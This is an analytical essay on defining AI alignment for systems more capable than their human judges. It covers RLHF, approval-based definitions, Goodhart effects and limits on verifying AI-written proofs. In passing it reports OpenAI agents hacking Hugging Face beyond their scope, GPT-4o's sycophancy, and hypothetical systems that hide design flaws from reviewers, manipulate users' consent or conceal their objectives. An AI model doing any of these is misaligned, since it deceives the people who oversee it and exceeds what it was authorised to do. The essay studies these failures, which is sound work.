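# Defining AI alignment for systems more capable than the people who judge them

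## What a definition of alignment does and where a human judge enters it

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people intend or value. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the modern concern to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The phrase "AI alignment" appeared around 2016 among researchers thinking about future systems far more capable than people. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, recounts how the phrase then spread to work on ordinary products such as chatbots and picked up new meanings.

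Even official documents define alignment differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, notes that existing definitions are not all compatible. It reports that much current research settles for "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still largely do not know what goals or values, if any, present systems have. A system that has behaved as intended so far but would stop if it got the chance could count as aligned under the second definition but not under the first.

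Most practical work on alignment relies at some stage on people to judge whether a system's output is good. Here, "the judge" means whoever does this, whether a person, a panel or a model trained to imitate them, and "the operator" means the person or group whose wishes the system should serve. When the system's work becomes too difficult for the judge to assess, alignment might only be hard to establish, or the word might no longer have a clear meaning. Which is true depends on what role the judge had.

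### Definition, target, signal and test

Someone who describes a system as "aligned using human feedback" may be talking about any of four things:

- The definition states what makes the claim "this system is aligned" true.
- The target is whose wishes or values count, and which of them.
- The training signal is the information that developers use to change the system.
- The test is the evidence that people gather to find out whether the claim is true.

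Safety engineers already use a similar division. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* borrows their sequence: specify the properties a system should have, validate that those properties are desirable, build the system, and verify that it meets the specification. Großmann likewise separates choosing a target from assessing whether a system meets it. The definition needs to be a separate step because nobody can verify alignment without first settling what counts as alignment.

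Suppose a town council asks an AI system to design a road bridge, and the town engineer looks over the drawings. The council is the operator and the engineer is the judge.

The engineer can enter the definition by setting the target. "What the council wants" is vague, and Großmann repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of what it might mean: instructions (two lanes, under budget), intentions (a crossing that people will use), preferences, interests (what would be good for the town, whether or not the council has noticed) and values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that a claim of alignment is incomplete until someone says for whom the system is aligned, to what degree and by what standard. If the council leaves all this to the engineer, she might choose a bridge that carries forty-tonne lorries for a hundred years.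 Her wish then sets the target, but her skill at reading stress calculations doesn't affect what she wishes for.

She can also enter at the signal. For example, the developer may have trained the system by showing engineers like her pairs of designs and rewarding the one they preferred. If they regularly overlooked weak joints, the system may have learned to draw them, which is a real harm. At the test, which is her review before construction, the same blind spot leads the council to believe something false about the design. Her mistake doesn't change what "aligned" means in either place, because a weak joint still falls short of what the council asked for.

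Under one definition, the system is aligned if it is trying to give the council the bridge the council asked for (a version of intent alignment, which has its own section later). Under another, it is aligned if the engineer approves its designs. These definitions disagree if the system hides an undersized joint behind cladding because drawings of that kind win approval, and the engineer approves. The system is then misaligned by the intent definition, and the engineer has made an error. By the approval definition it is aligned, and she cannot be wrong about that because her approval is what makes it true. Definitions of this second kind are called approval-based, and they are the only ones in which a weakness in the judge is also a weakness in the concept of alignment.

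People can slip from one kind to the other without noticing, usually when they specify the target. "What the engineer wants" can mean the bridge she wants or the drawing she would sign. Taking the drawing she would sign as the target puts her approval back into the definition.

Großmann argues against judging alignment by outcomes, although doing so would remove the need for a judge. An aligned system can cause harm by accident, just as a well-designed bridge can fall because the soil survey was wrong, and a misaligned system can fail to cause any harm. Unless someone fixes the relevant intention in advance, almost any bad result can later be called "unintended". The alternative is to compare what a system does with its intended scope, as in an actual case he mentions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called the hacking of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents a "misalignment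 incident". One agent had written that the exploit was outside the intended scope, and that it should continue because its peers were doing it. Departure from the intended scope is enough for that label, whatever damage follows.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Human judgment most often enters the training signal through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a model that predicts text, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. OpenAI hired 40 contractors as labelers, who wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the labelers ranked alternative answers to each of 33,000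 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate model, the reward model, to predict which answer a labeler would prefer. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores. The reward model thus stands in for the human judge and can rate far more answers than 40 people could.

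InstructGPT also shows how the four items can differ within one project. Ouyang and colleagues define their aim as a model that acts in accordance with the user's intention, including unspoken intentions such as not being misled. By their own account, the target they reached was the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than any broader "human values". The signal was the labelers' rankings. The main test was labelers' ratings of answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points). Other labelers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

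That last result is some evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of a few contractors. But a flaw that labelers in general overlook would go undetected in both the training and the test. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists the assumptions involved: raters recognise good performance, and the reward model represents the raters faithfully. Even if both assumptions failed, the stated definition would be unaffected, because "acts in accordance with the user's intention" does not require the labelers to be right.

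Developers have since varied the signal. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that RLHF is still the foundational technique and that all the leading laboratories use it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes some newer methods that learn directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. Other methods replace some or all of the human ratings with ratings by an AI that follows written principles. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses criteria that a program can check, such as the correctness of a mathematical proof. In the bridge example, software that computes loads could supply the reward without anyone looking at a drawing. A developer who switches from ratings to such software changes the signal but still hasn't defined "aligned".

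### Three concepts that share the name

Jha and colleagues treat alignment as a relation, so any definition has to specify what is being aligned and with what. They distinguish three concepts, each tied to its own research programme.

| Concept | Condition | What is aligned | With what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Aligned if the system does what we want it to do; misaligned so far as its outputs fall short of the most competent possible | Locally measurable behaviour | Developers' intentions |
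| Social judiciousness | Misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends | Deployed systems in realistic settings | Some external normative standard |
| Takeover avoidance | Misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world | What a future, highly capable system optimises for | Targets other than takeover |

Their paper is mainly about conflicts between these ideals. For instance, training a model so that its written reasoning looks unobjectionable may count as progress on task reliability while teaching the model to hide its intent, which is the opposite of what a researcher worried about takeover wants. Whether human judgement is part of each concept's meaning is a separate question, answered here from the wording of the definitions.

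The definition of task reliability refers to what humans want but not to how they rate outputs, so an output can fall short of the most competent possible one even if no living person could identify where. The definition also counts plain incompetence as misalignment, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* separates a system's abilities from how it tends to use them. The "what is aligned" column creates the risk of sliding into an approval-based definition. If only measurable behaviour counts, and a panel of raters does the measuring, the concept can cover only what those raters are able to judge.

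The definition of social judiciousness depends on the word "undesirable". Someone must supply the standard for what is undesirable, so human values are part of the meaning. But whether a system has made a trend worse is a question about society, and users' approval does not settle it. Jha and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers wished, and leaves its audience addicted or polarised. The skill of human judges enters the definition only if "undesirable" means "what a panel of judges would call undesirable on seeing the results".

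Takeover avoidance also needs a standard of desirability, but making a judge's approval part of its definition would be a more serious mistake than for the other concepts. The concern is a system that conceals its real objective until people can no longer interfere. If alignment depended on approval, that system would count as aligned as long as it concealed its objective successfully.

Jha and colleagues also ask researchers to separate an ideal of alignment from the "alignment proxies" they use in experiments. Nobody has a superhuman system to experiment on, so people who care about takeover study proxies such as whether a current model has preference-like states and whether those states are acceptable. These proxies are part of the test for alignment. A good result is evidence about the ideal, but people can dispute how strong that evidence is.

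### Two questions to put to any definition

Every definition in the sections that follow faces the same two questions, which are this report's own device and not an established test.

The changed-judge question is whether the verdict changes when the judge's skill changes but the system and the world stay the same. The system must be held fixed as it is after training, because a better judge during training would have produced a different system, which is a fact about the training signal. The operator's wishes must stay fixed too. If the council decides that it wants a tunnel, a bridge-building system may well stop being aligned with the council, but that is not a fault in any definition.

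A "yes" is a defect when judged quality (how good an output looks to the judge) can differ from true quality (how good it is by the standard the judge is trying to apply). But on a matter of taste, such as the colour of the railings, the council's verdict may be all there is to get right. A "no" has a drawback too, because a claim that is true independently of every judge may be impossible for any judge to check.

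The changed-system question is whether the same definition still gives a verdict, and whether that verdict still means the same thing, once the system becomes more capable or is replaced by a successor. A successor is a system that the original builds, trains or turns itself into. A definition can still give a verdict whose meaning has changed, since a formula may keep producing answers long after they have stopped being about anything people cared about.

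A definition can do well on one question and badly on the other. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, call an AI system $A$ aligned with a human $H$ when

$$|U(A) - U(H)| < \varepsilon,$$

where $U$ is the average score of their outputs on an ideal measure that covers both competence and conformity to values, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Say that a human engineer's bridges average 70, the system's average 71, and $\varepsilon$ is 2. The system is aligned. A reviewer who becomes better at rating bridges changes neither figure, because $U$ is the ideal measure and not anybody's estimate of it, so the verdict does not depend on the judge's skill. Now let the system improve until its bridges average 95. The gap is 25 and the system no longer counts as aligned, though its bridges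 have only got better. Kim and colleagues see this themselves. They state that the definition does not apply to superintelligence, for which human performance is a floor and no longer the goal, and they offer a separate definition for that case.

### "Users rate its answers highly"

On the crudest approval-based definition, a system is aligned if its users rate its answers highly. OpenAI came close to testing this definition in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's behaviour evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, based on the users' response,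 but began withdrawing it on 28 April because it flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

By the ratings definition, the model those users tried was aligned. OpenAI could call the launch a mistake only because it had a different standard, the Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI had used ratings as a signal and as a test. If ratings had also been its definition of alignment, it would have had no grounds for overruling them. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That change would still rely on user satisfaction, but measure it later.

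The expert testers and the trial users reacted differently to the same model, which gives a rough answer to the changed-judge question. The answer is rough because the testers had different concerns from the users as well as more experience, and their objection was a feeling about tone that nobody had yet identified as sycophancy. The argument doesn't depend on this incident, though. A user who believes a wrong answer about a bridge's load limit may rate it highly, but after a course in structural engineering the same user will not, even though the answer and the bridge are unchanged.

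For the changed-system question, suppose the system becomes much more capable. Users can still rate its answers, so the ratings definition can still be applied, but it is less clear what the result means. While users can spot a bad answer, a high rating is some evidence that the answer is right. Once they can't detect the differences that matter, it may show only that the answer was pleasant to read. The next section presents the argument against approval-based definitions, which explains why greater capability should make high ratings a poorer guide to correctness. The problem is plainer when a successor replaces the system. High ratings for one model imply nothing about the next, which has to be rated separately, and if the successor spends all its time training other models, it may have no users to rate it, so the definition can't be applied.

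## The argument that approval-based definitions fail as capability grows

User ratings are a careless kind of approval, because people click a thumb in a second or two and rarely check anything first. A fairer version of the definition lets the judge look properly and covers all of the system's work: a system is aligned if, on every task, the judge approves of its output. In symbols, a system $A$ is aligned, relative to a judge $J$ and a set of tasks $T$, when

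$$J(x, A(x)) = 1 \quad \text{for every task } x \text{ in } T.$$

Here $A(x)$ is what the system produces for task $x$, and $J$ equals 1 if the judge approves of it and 0 otherwise.

### Christiano's approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, developed the most explicit proposal of this kind from 2014 onward. Its main statement, Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, describes a human, Hugh, who oversees an AI agent, Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it if he "considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The rating is hypothetical, so Hugh doesn't have to rate anything in practice, and the designer can assume he has a few hours per decision, powerful computers, assistants or the benefit of hindsight. Christiano prefers a few hours to a very long time because a person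 who reflects for long enough might end up with different priorities, which is a problem for definitions that appeal to an idealised judge.

Even considered approval needs a carefully chosen scale, because a judge who makes no mistake about the facts can still give ratings that lead an agent to take a foolish risk. Christiano imagines an agent, Arthur, deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that his judge, Hugh, knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh should instead rate crossing highly only when Arthur knows the bridge is safe, or give a very bad rating to crossing a bridge that will collapse and a small penalty to excess caution.

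Christiano offered this as a way for an agent to choose actions, not as a definition of "aligned", and he acknowledges its limits. An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. At chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if they aren't. An operator might accept that handicap in a design in return for safety, but it is stranger in a definition, because Arthur would become misaligned by playing a winning move whose point Hugh couldn't see.

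Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a later essay by Christiano, uses an example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, to show how much Hugh needs to know. Hugh only needs to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given Arthur's evidence and the time Arthur has to think. He doesn't need to find out where it is. In general, Hugh must know everything that the AI system knows, but he doesn't need to know more. This requirement is far weaker than omniscience and makes considered approval seem achievable for an agent of modest ability, but it grows every time the agent learns something.

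### The argument

The case against the definition has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A judge's ability to tell good outputs from bad has a limit, even with hours to think.
2. As systems become more capable, more of their outputs fall beyond that limit.
3. Selecting outputs for approval favours the ones that the judge overrates.
4. Therefore what the judge approves and what the operator meant come apart, and they come further apart as capability grows.

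The town engineer can check a conventional girder bridge. A more capable system might offer her a thousand variants of a bridge that uses a new composite material and a shape no one has built. She can only partly follow the calculations for some of them. If the system keeps the variants she is most willing to approve, it will keep some because they are good and others because she doesn't notice their faults.

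The first premise alone refutes the definition, because one wrongly approved bridge, such as the one with the hidden joint, is a counterexample. The other two premises support a claim about a trend, which makes the argument matter for future systems. Someone who rejects those two could conclude that the definition is false but harmless, since approval would remain a good enough guide.

### Three ways for approval to go wrong

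Sometimes the judge cannot reach an informed verdict. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts how a senior colleague tried to read an AI-written paper that claimed to solve one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. His verdict was about the writing, and the proof may still be correct. By the approval definition, the system has failed on that task whether or not the theorem is true.

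In other cases the judge understands the output well enough to form a view, but the view is wrong. With the undersized joint behind the cladding, for example, the engineer feels no uncertainty, so nothing prompts her to ask for help.

The system may also change the judge. Christiano's later essay raises the worry that training an agent on human ratings will optimise its actions so heavily that merely looking at one distorts a person's judgement. He notes that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026), which argues against fixing an AI system's values in advance, describes a slower version. In its example, an assistant must get consent before it takes consequential actions. It becomes part of its users' lives and builds rapport with them, because trusting users are easier to assist. Eventually they give explicit and, in a way, sincere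 consent to things they would never have approved without the relationship.

More time and better tools may make up for what a judge doesn't know. They help less when she is confidently mistaken, because she has to suspect a mistake before she uses them. When the system has changed the judge, the definition also becomes ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether to use her approval from before or after the system influenced her. If her present approval counts, the definition would let a system become aligned by influencing the judge without changing its own conduct.

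### What selection does to a judged score

The premise about selection is a case of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular form is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms. In the simplest, called regressional, the option with the highest score has, on average, been scored too high by chance, even when nobody deceives the judge and the judge does not change.

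A small model shows how large the effect is. Let each candidate output have a true quality $V$ and let the judge make an error $E$, so that the judged score is

$$S = V + E.$$

Suppose $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_E$. The system generates $n$ candidates and delivers the one with the highest $S$. The expected maximum of $n$ standard normal variables, $m_n$, is about 3.24 when $n$ is 1000.

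The score $S$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}$, so the winner's expected score is $m_n\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}$. For normal variables, the share of any score that reflects true quality is on average $\sigma_V^2/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2)$. Multiplying the two gives the winner's expected true quality:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{winner}}] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}}\; m_n.$$

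With $\sigma_V$ fixed at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Candidates | Spread of the judge's errors, $\sigma_E$ | Winner's judged score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 1000 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.88 | 3.44 |
| 10 | 3 | 4.87 | 0.49 |
| 1000 | 3 | 10.25 | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 15.4 | 1.54 |

In the two rows with 1000 candidates, tripling the size of the judge's errors more than doubles her score for the winner but reduces the winner's true quality by more than half. Anyone who saw only the scores would think the second system was better.

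The table also gives some support to defenders of approval. For a fixed judge, more candidates always mean better outputs, even though the gap between score and quality widens. If greater capability meant only a longer search, high approval would exaggerate the system's merits but never become worthless. The argument therefore needs the judge's errors to grow as well, and the premise that outputs pass the judge's limit provides this. When a system moves from girders to novel composites, its designs become harder to assess, so $\sigma_E$ rises. The resulting loss can outweigh the benefit of searching. The judge with the larger errors gets no more from a million candidates than the better judge gets from about 40.

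All of this assumes that errors are normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Some errors may have heavier tails, as they would if the engineer misjudged most designs only slightly but was completely fooled by a few unusual ones. When the errors have much heavier tails than the true qualities, a huge score is far more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional quality. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme example. If $E$ follows it with scale 1 and $V$ is still standard normal, the better-scoring of two candidates has an expected true quality of about 0.24, but the best-scoring of 1000 has about 0.006, which is barely above the average of 0 for a candidate picked at random.

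Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove a related result for RLHF in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Developers usually penalise a model for drifting far from its starting behaviour, hoping to limit this sort of over-optimisation. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward under that penalty while being no more useful than the model they started from. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, a weak enough penalty lets true usefulness keep rising. The errors looked light-tailed in the existing reward models they tested. The disastrous case is therefore proven to be possible, but the measurements so far don't show that it is usual. A person judging an unfamiliar design might also make errors with a different distribution from a reward model's.

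### Checking may be easier than producing

A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. When checking is much easier than solving, a judge can supervise a system far more capable than she is, up to a limit well beyond what she could produce herself. This reply should be strongest in mathematics, since a proof contains the evidence for its own conclusion.

OpenAI provided a large test on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, mostly the work of an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4000 problems to the model. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. For 42%, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

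When a proof is written in Lean, the program checks whether the formal statement follows from the axioms and reports an error if the proof fails, so the answer to that question does not depend on the judge's skill. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard Lean library's definition of the function, which, as Leech and colleagues point out, leaves little room for rigging. A mathematician who could never have found the proof can read those nine lines and decide whether they express the claim she cares about.

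Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statements in the release match the original problems, and on 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done so. In late October OpenAI announced a separate result, a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on firm mathematical foundations. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess it. They checked that the Lean code, about a million lines, corresponded to the problem, and on 10 November said they were satisfied. But they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

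This is the best evidence that people can responsibly accept work they couldn't produce or even follow. The physicists' approval was meaningful because the program did the part of the judging that they couldn't. They only had to judge whether the code was about the right problem, and they had the expertise to do that.

A Lean check doesn't even show that the accompanying written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen demonstrate this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). The polynomial $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this fact, which factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model instead returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean accepted it, although the written proof was still wrong.

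Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One estimate in the written paper needs only four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem requires five and so proves something weaker. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports Hansen's view that the code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, by an argument that differs from the paper's. That may be good enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but someone who plans to reuse a lemma from the paper should be more careful.

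A proof checker also cannot determine whether a result is new or worth having. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed. Formal proofs of those solutions would have passed any check. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field from the 2026 release. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

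More than half of the results had no complete Lean proof, so mathematicians had to check them in the usual way. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two borrowed from it. It also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit caught the error, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Either way, people found a consequential mistake in work that very few of them could have produced.

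But they were not close to finishing. Infobae reported on 29 November that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to prove correct or repairable, and some to contain possibly serious errors. One of the headline results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry, was still unverified in late November. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, quotes Dongryul Kim, a number theorist whose work the result simplifies. He was glad the problem was solved but didn't know whether anyone yet understood the proof.

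So the reply that checking is easy holds only for some tasks. Checking has to take little effort, and in mathematics it came to do so only where somebody could write the standard down formally. That is partly possible for the council's bridge. A program can verify that a design carries forty-tonne lorries under stated assumptions about wind and soil, but the council also wanted a crossing that people would use, and no formal statement captures that. Judging a plan also requires predicting what will happen when somebody carries it out, whereas a proof can be checked from its text alone. The 722 manuscripts give little reason to expect that judges could keep up with tasks of that kind, since even in mathematics, the most checkable subject, a single day's output kept the experts busy for weeks.

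### Errors may be random

The premise about selection might also fail if the judge's errors followed no pattern that a system could use. But errors can be "random" in two senses, and only one of them supports this objection.

If "random" means that the errors are unrelated to true quality, randomness is no defence, because the errors in the normal model were random in that sense and the winner's score was still inflated. If it means that the errors differ from one judge to the next, averaging their ratings helps. The average of nine independent ratings has a third of the spread of a single one, so nine judges, each with $\sigma_E = 3$, would do as well as one judge with $\sigma_E = 1$. The expected quality of the winner among 1000 would then rise from 1.02 to 2.29.

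Averaging judgments does not remove mistakes that the judges share. Suppose the error variance is 9, and 4 of that comes from something every engineer learned wrongly at college. Even with an unlimited panel, $\sigma_E$ is still 2 and the expected quality levels off at about 1.45. Shared mistakes are also the ones a system can learn, because they recur in the training data. Experiments on human judges are needed to measure how large these mistakes are in practice.

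A system might have learned where its judges make mistakes and still not exploit those mistakes. Christiano grants that an agent that maximises a judge's approval might find actions that the judge rates highly because of a misunderstanding. He suggests building the agent so that its internal steps also follow the judge's approval. Such an agent wouldn't search for errors in the ratings, because the judge wouldn't approve of the search. Christiano also expects mistakes in this kind of design to do limited harm. If the judge doesn't care and rates superficially, the agent behaves half-heartedly and people soon notice, unless the judge has approved of actions that conceal the problem.

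This is a good reason to think that approval-directed agents could be safer than agents with goals of their own. But it doesn't fix the definition. If Hugh approves of everything two agents do, the definition counts them as equally aligned, even if one exploits his errors and the other refrains. Anyone who prefers the second agent is relying on a fact about what it is trying to do.

Selection also doesn't require the system to intend anything. In RLHF, the developer's training algorithm carries out the search by strengthening whatever scored well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) measured the effect using a large reward model in place of the human judge. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores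 kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Unlike in the normal model, pushing harder eventually made the outputs worse. Because the judge was itself a model, the result shows that a learned imitation of a judge can be exploited, but leaves open how far the same holds for a person who thinks for several hours.

### Refusing whatever one cannot follow

The judge could also approve only work she understands. This would prevent many wrong approvals, but however capable the system became, she would reject any good work she didn't understand.

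Christiano illustrates the choice with an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can reject it because they don't understand it and permanently give up a large range of things their AI could do. He doubts that people could keep refusing for long. Someone who could opt out of competition might proceed slowly and carefully, but countries and companies that wait fall behind those that don't.

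Mathematicians have experienced a mild version of this. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the 722 manuscripts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. That would be a sensible policy for any busy person, but he would have missed a theorem if one of the deleted proofs was correct.

If a judge approves work freely, an approval-based definition counts faulty systems as aligned. If she instead refuses to approve work she can't follow, it counts an excellent system as misaligned because some of its work is beyond her understanding. Refusal also works only when she notices that she can't follow. She would reject an argument that baffled her, but she could still approve a wrong argument that seemed clear.

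Christiano prefers to strengthen the judge along with the system. Arthur might advise Hugh while Hugh rates him, help to define a better overseer, or oversee a more powerful successor himself. Debate and amplification, two methods of giving judges AI assistance, develop that idea. This may work as a way of training systems, but what counts as aligned under the definition would still change with the judge, because a better-equipped Hugh may reject an output that he approved last year.

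## How well people judge systems that know more than they do

The argument against approval-based definitions relies on claims about people that experiments can check. A good experiment needs an answer key that doesn't depend on the judges, so that researchers can count the judges' mistakes. It also needs tasks the judges could not have done themselves. These requirements conflict, since the harder a task is, the fewer people can write the key. Researchers usually handle this by giving the judges less time or information than the people who wrote the key, although limiting a judge's time only imperfectly simulates a task beyond her ability.

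### Mistakes that judges do not notice

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective with no visible sign. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the fault, or saw such evidence and misread it. This is like the case of the engineer and the hidden joint, except that the participants may have been able to find the defects. In a preliminary study with 12 users, participants recognised their lapses afterwards.

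Confidence does fall on harder problems. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study with about two dozen participants, 86.4% felt able to verify an AI's answer to a simple problem and 59.1% to a complex one. At every level of difficulty, fewer people felt able to verify an answer than to solve the problem, although on the harder problems the difference was about one person. These figures measure only confidence, and the programmers were confident when they were wrong.

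Another way to study judges is to see whether experts agree with each other. For *NewsBench* (2026), experts checked factual claims in AI news reporting. Their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed over 200 claims that experts had passed and an AI judge had flagged as false. In 60% of these cases, the flag was right or the claim was arguable. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The sample contained only disputed claims, so 60% is not the experts' error rate.

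Experts did worse in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), where they rated AI-written research plans for a lung-cancer task. The gap between two experts' scores for the same plan was larger, on average, than the gap between the scores of the two kinds of agent being compared. The plans may have been too similar to rank, or the rating form may have been poor.

Mathematicians are much more reliable on proofs in their own field. The judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) marked AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect and flagged fewer than 3% as uncertain. They had a reference solution where one existed. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) gives their accuracy as 90.4%. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) used harder problems that mathematicians had encountered in their own research, and at least two expert referees graded each AI solution. One system solved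 a problem by a route that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) counts 16 proofs from three of the four systems. The referees found 13 flawed and 3 correct. But their reports were also the answer key, so these counts would not include an error that every referee missed.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives some further evidence that checking work is easier than producing it. Three AI models were right more often when judging the steps of their own mathematical solutions than when writing them. But this comparison makes checking look easier than it is, because a guess at whether a step is right succeeds far more often than a guess at the step itself.

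### Optimising against an imitation of the judge

A judge's mistakes matter more once something selects for them. In the experiment outlined in the previous section, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model as the judge because human ratings cost too much. The judge was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and they called its rating the gold score. Smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, imitated it. The researchers either had a language model write $n$ answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, or trained the language model to raise that score through reinforcement learning.

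They measured optimisation by a distance $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it began. When the model kept the best of $n$ answers, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of distance and $\beta$ sets how fast over-optimisation eats into it. The slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score peaks. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone.

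The divergence for the best of $n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the score peaks at about 150 candidates and returns to its starting level at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using up to 1000 candidates, then confirmed it with 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning has $\beta \log d$ instead of $\beta d$.

Independent, normally distributed errors cannot produce this decline, so the proxies' errors must have been distributed differently or systematically related to the answers.

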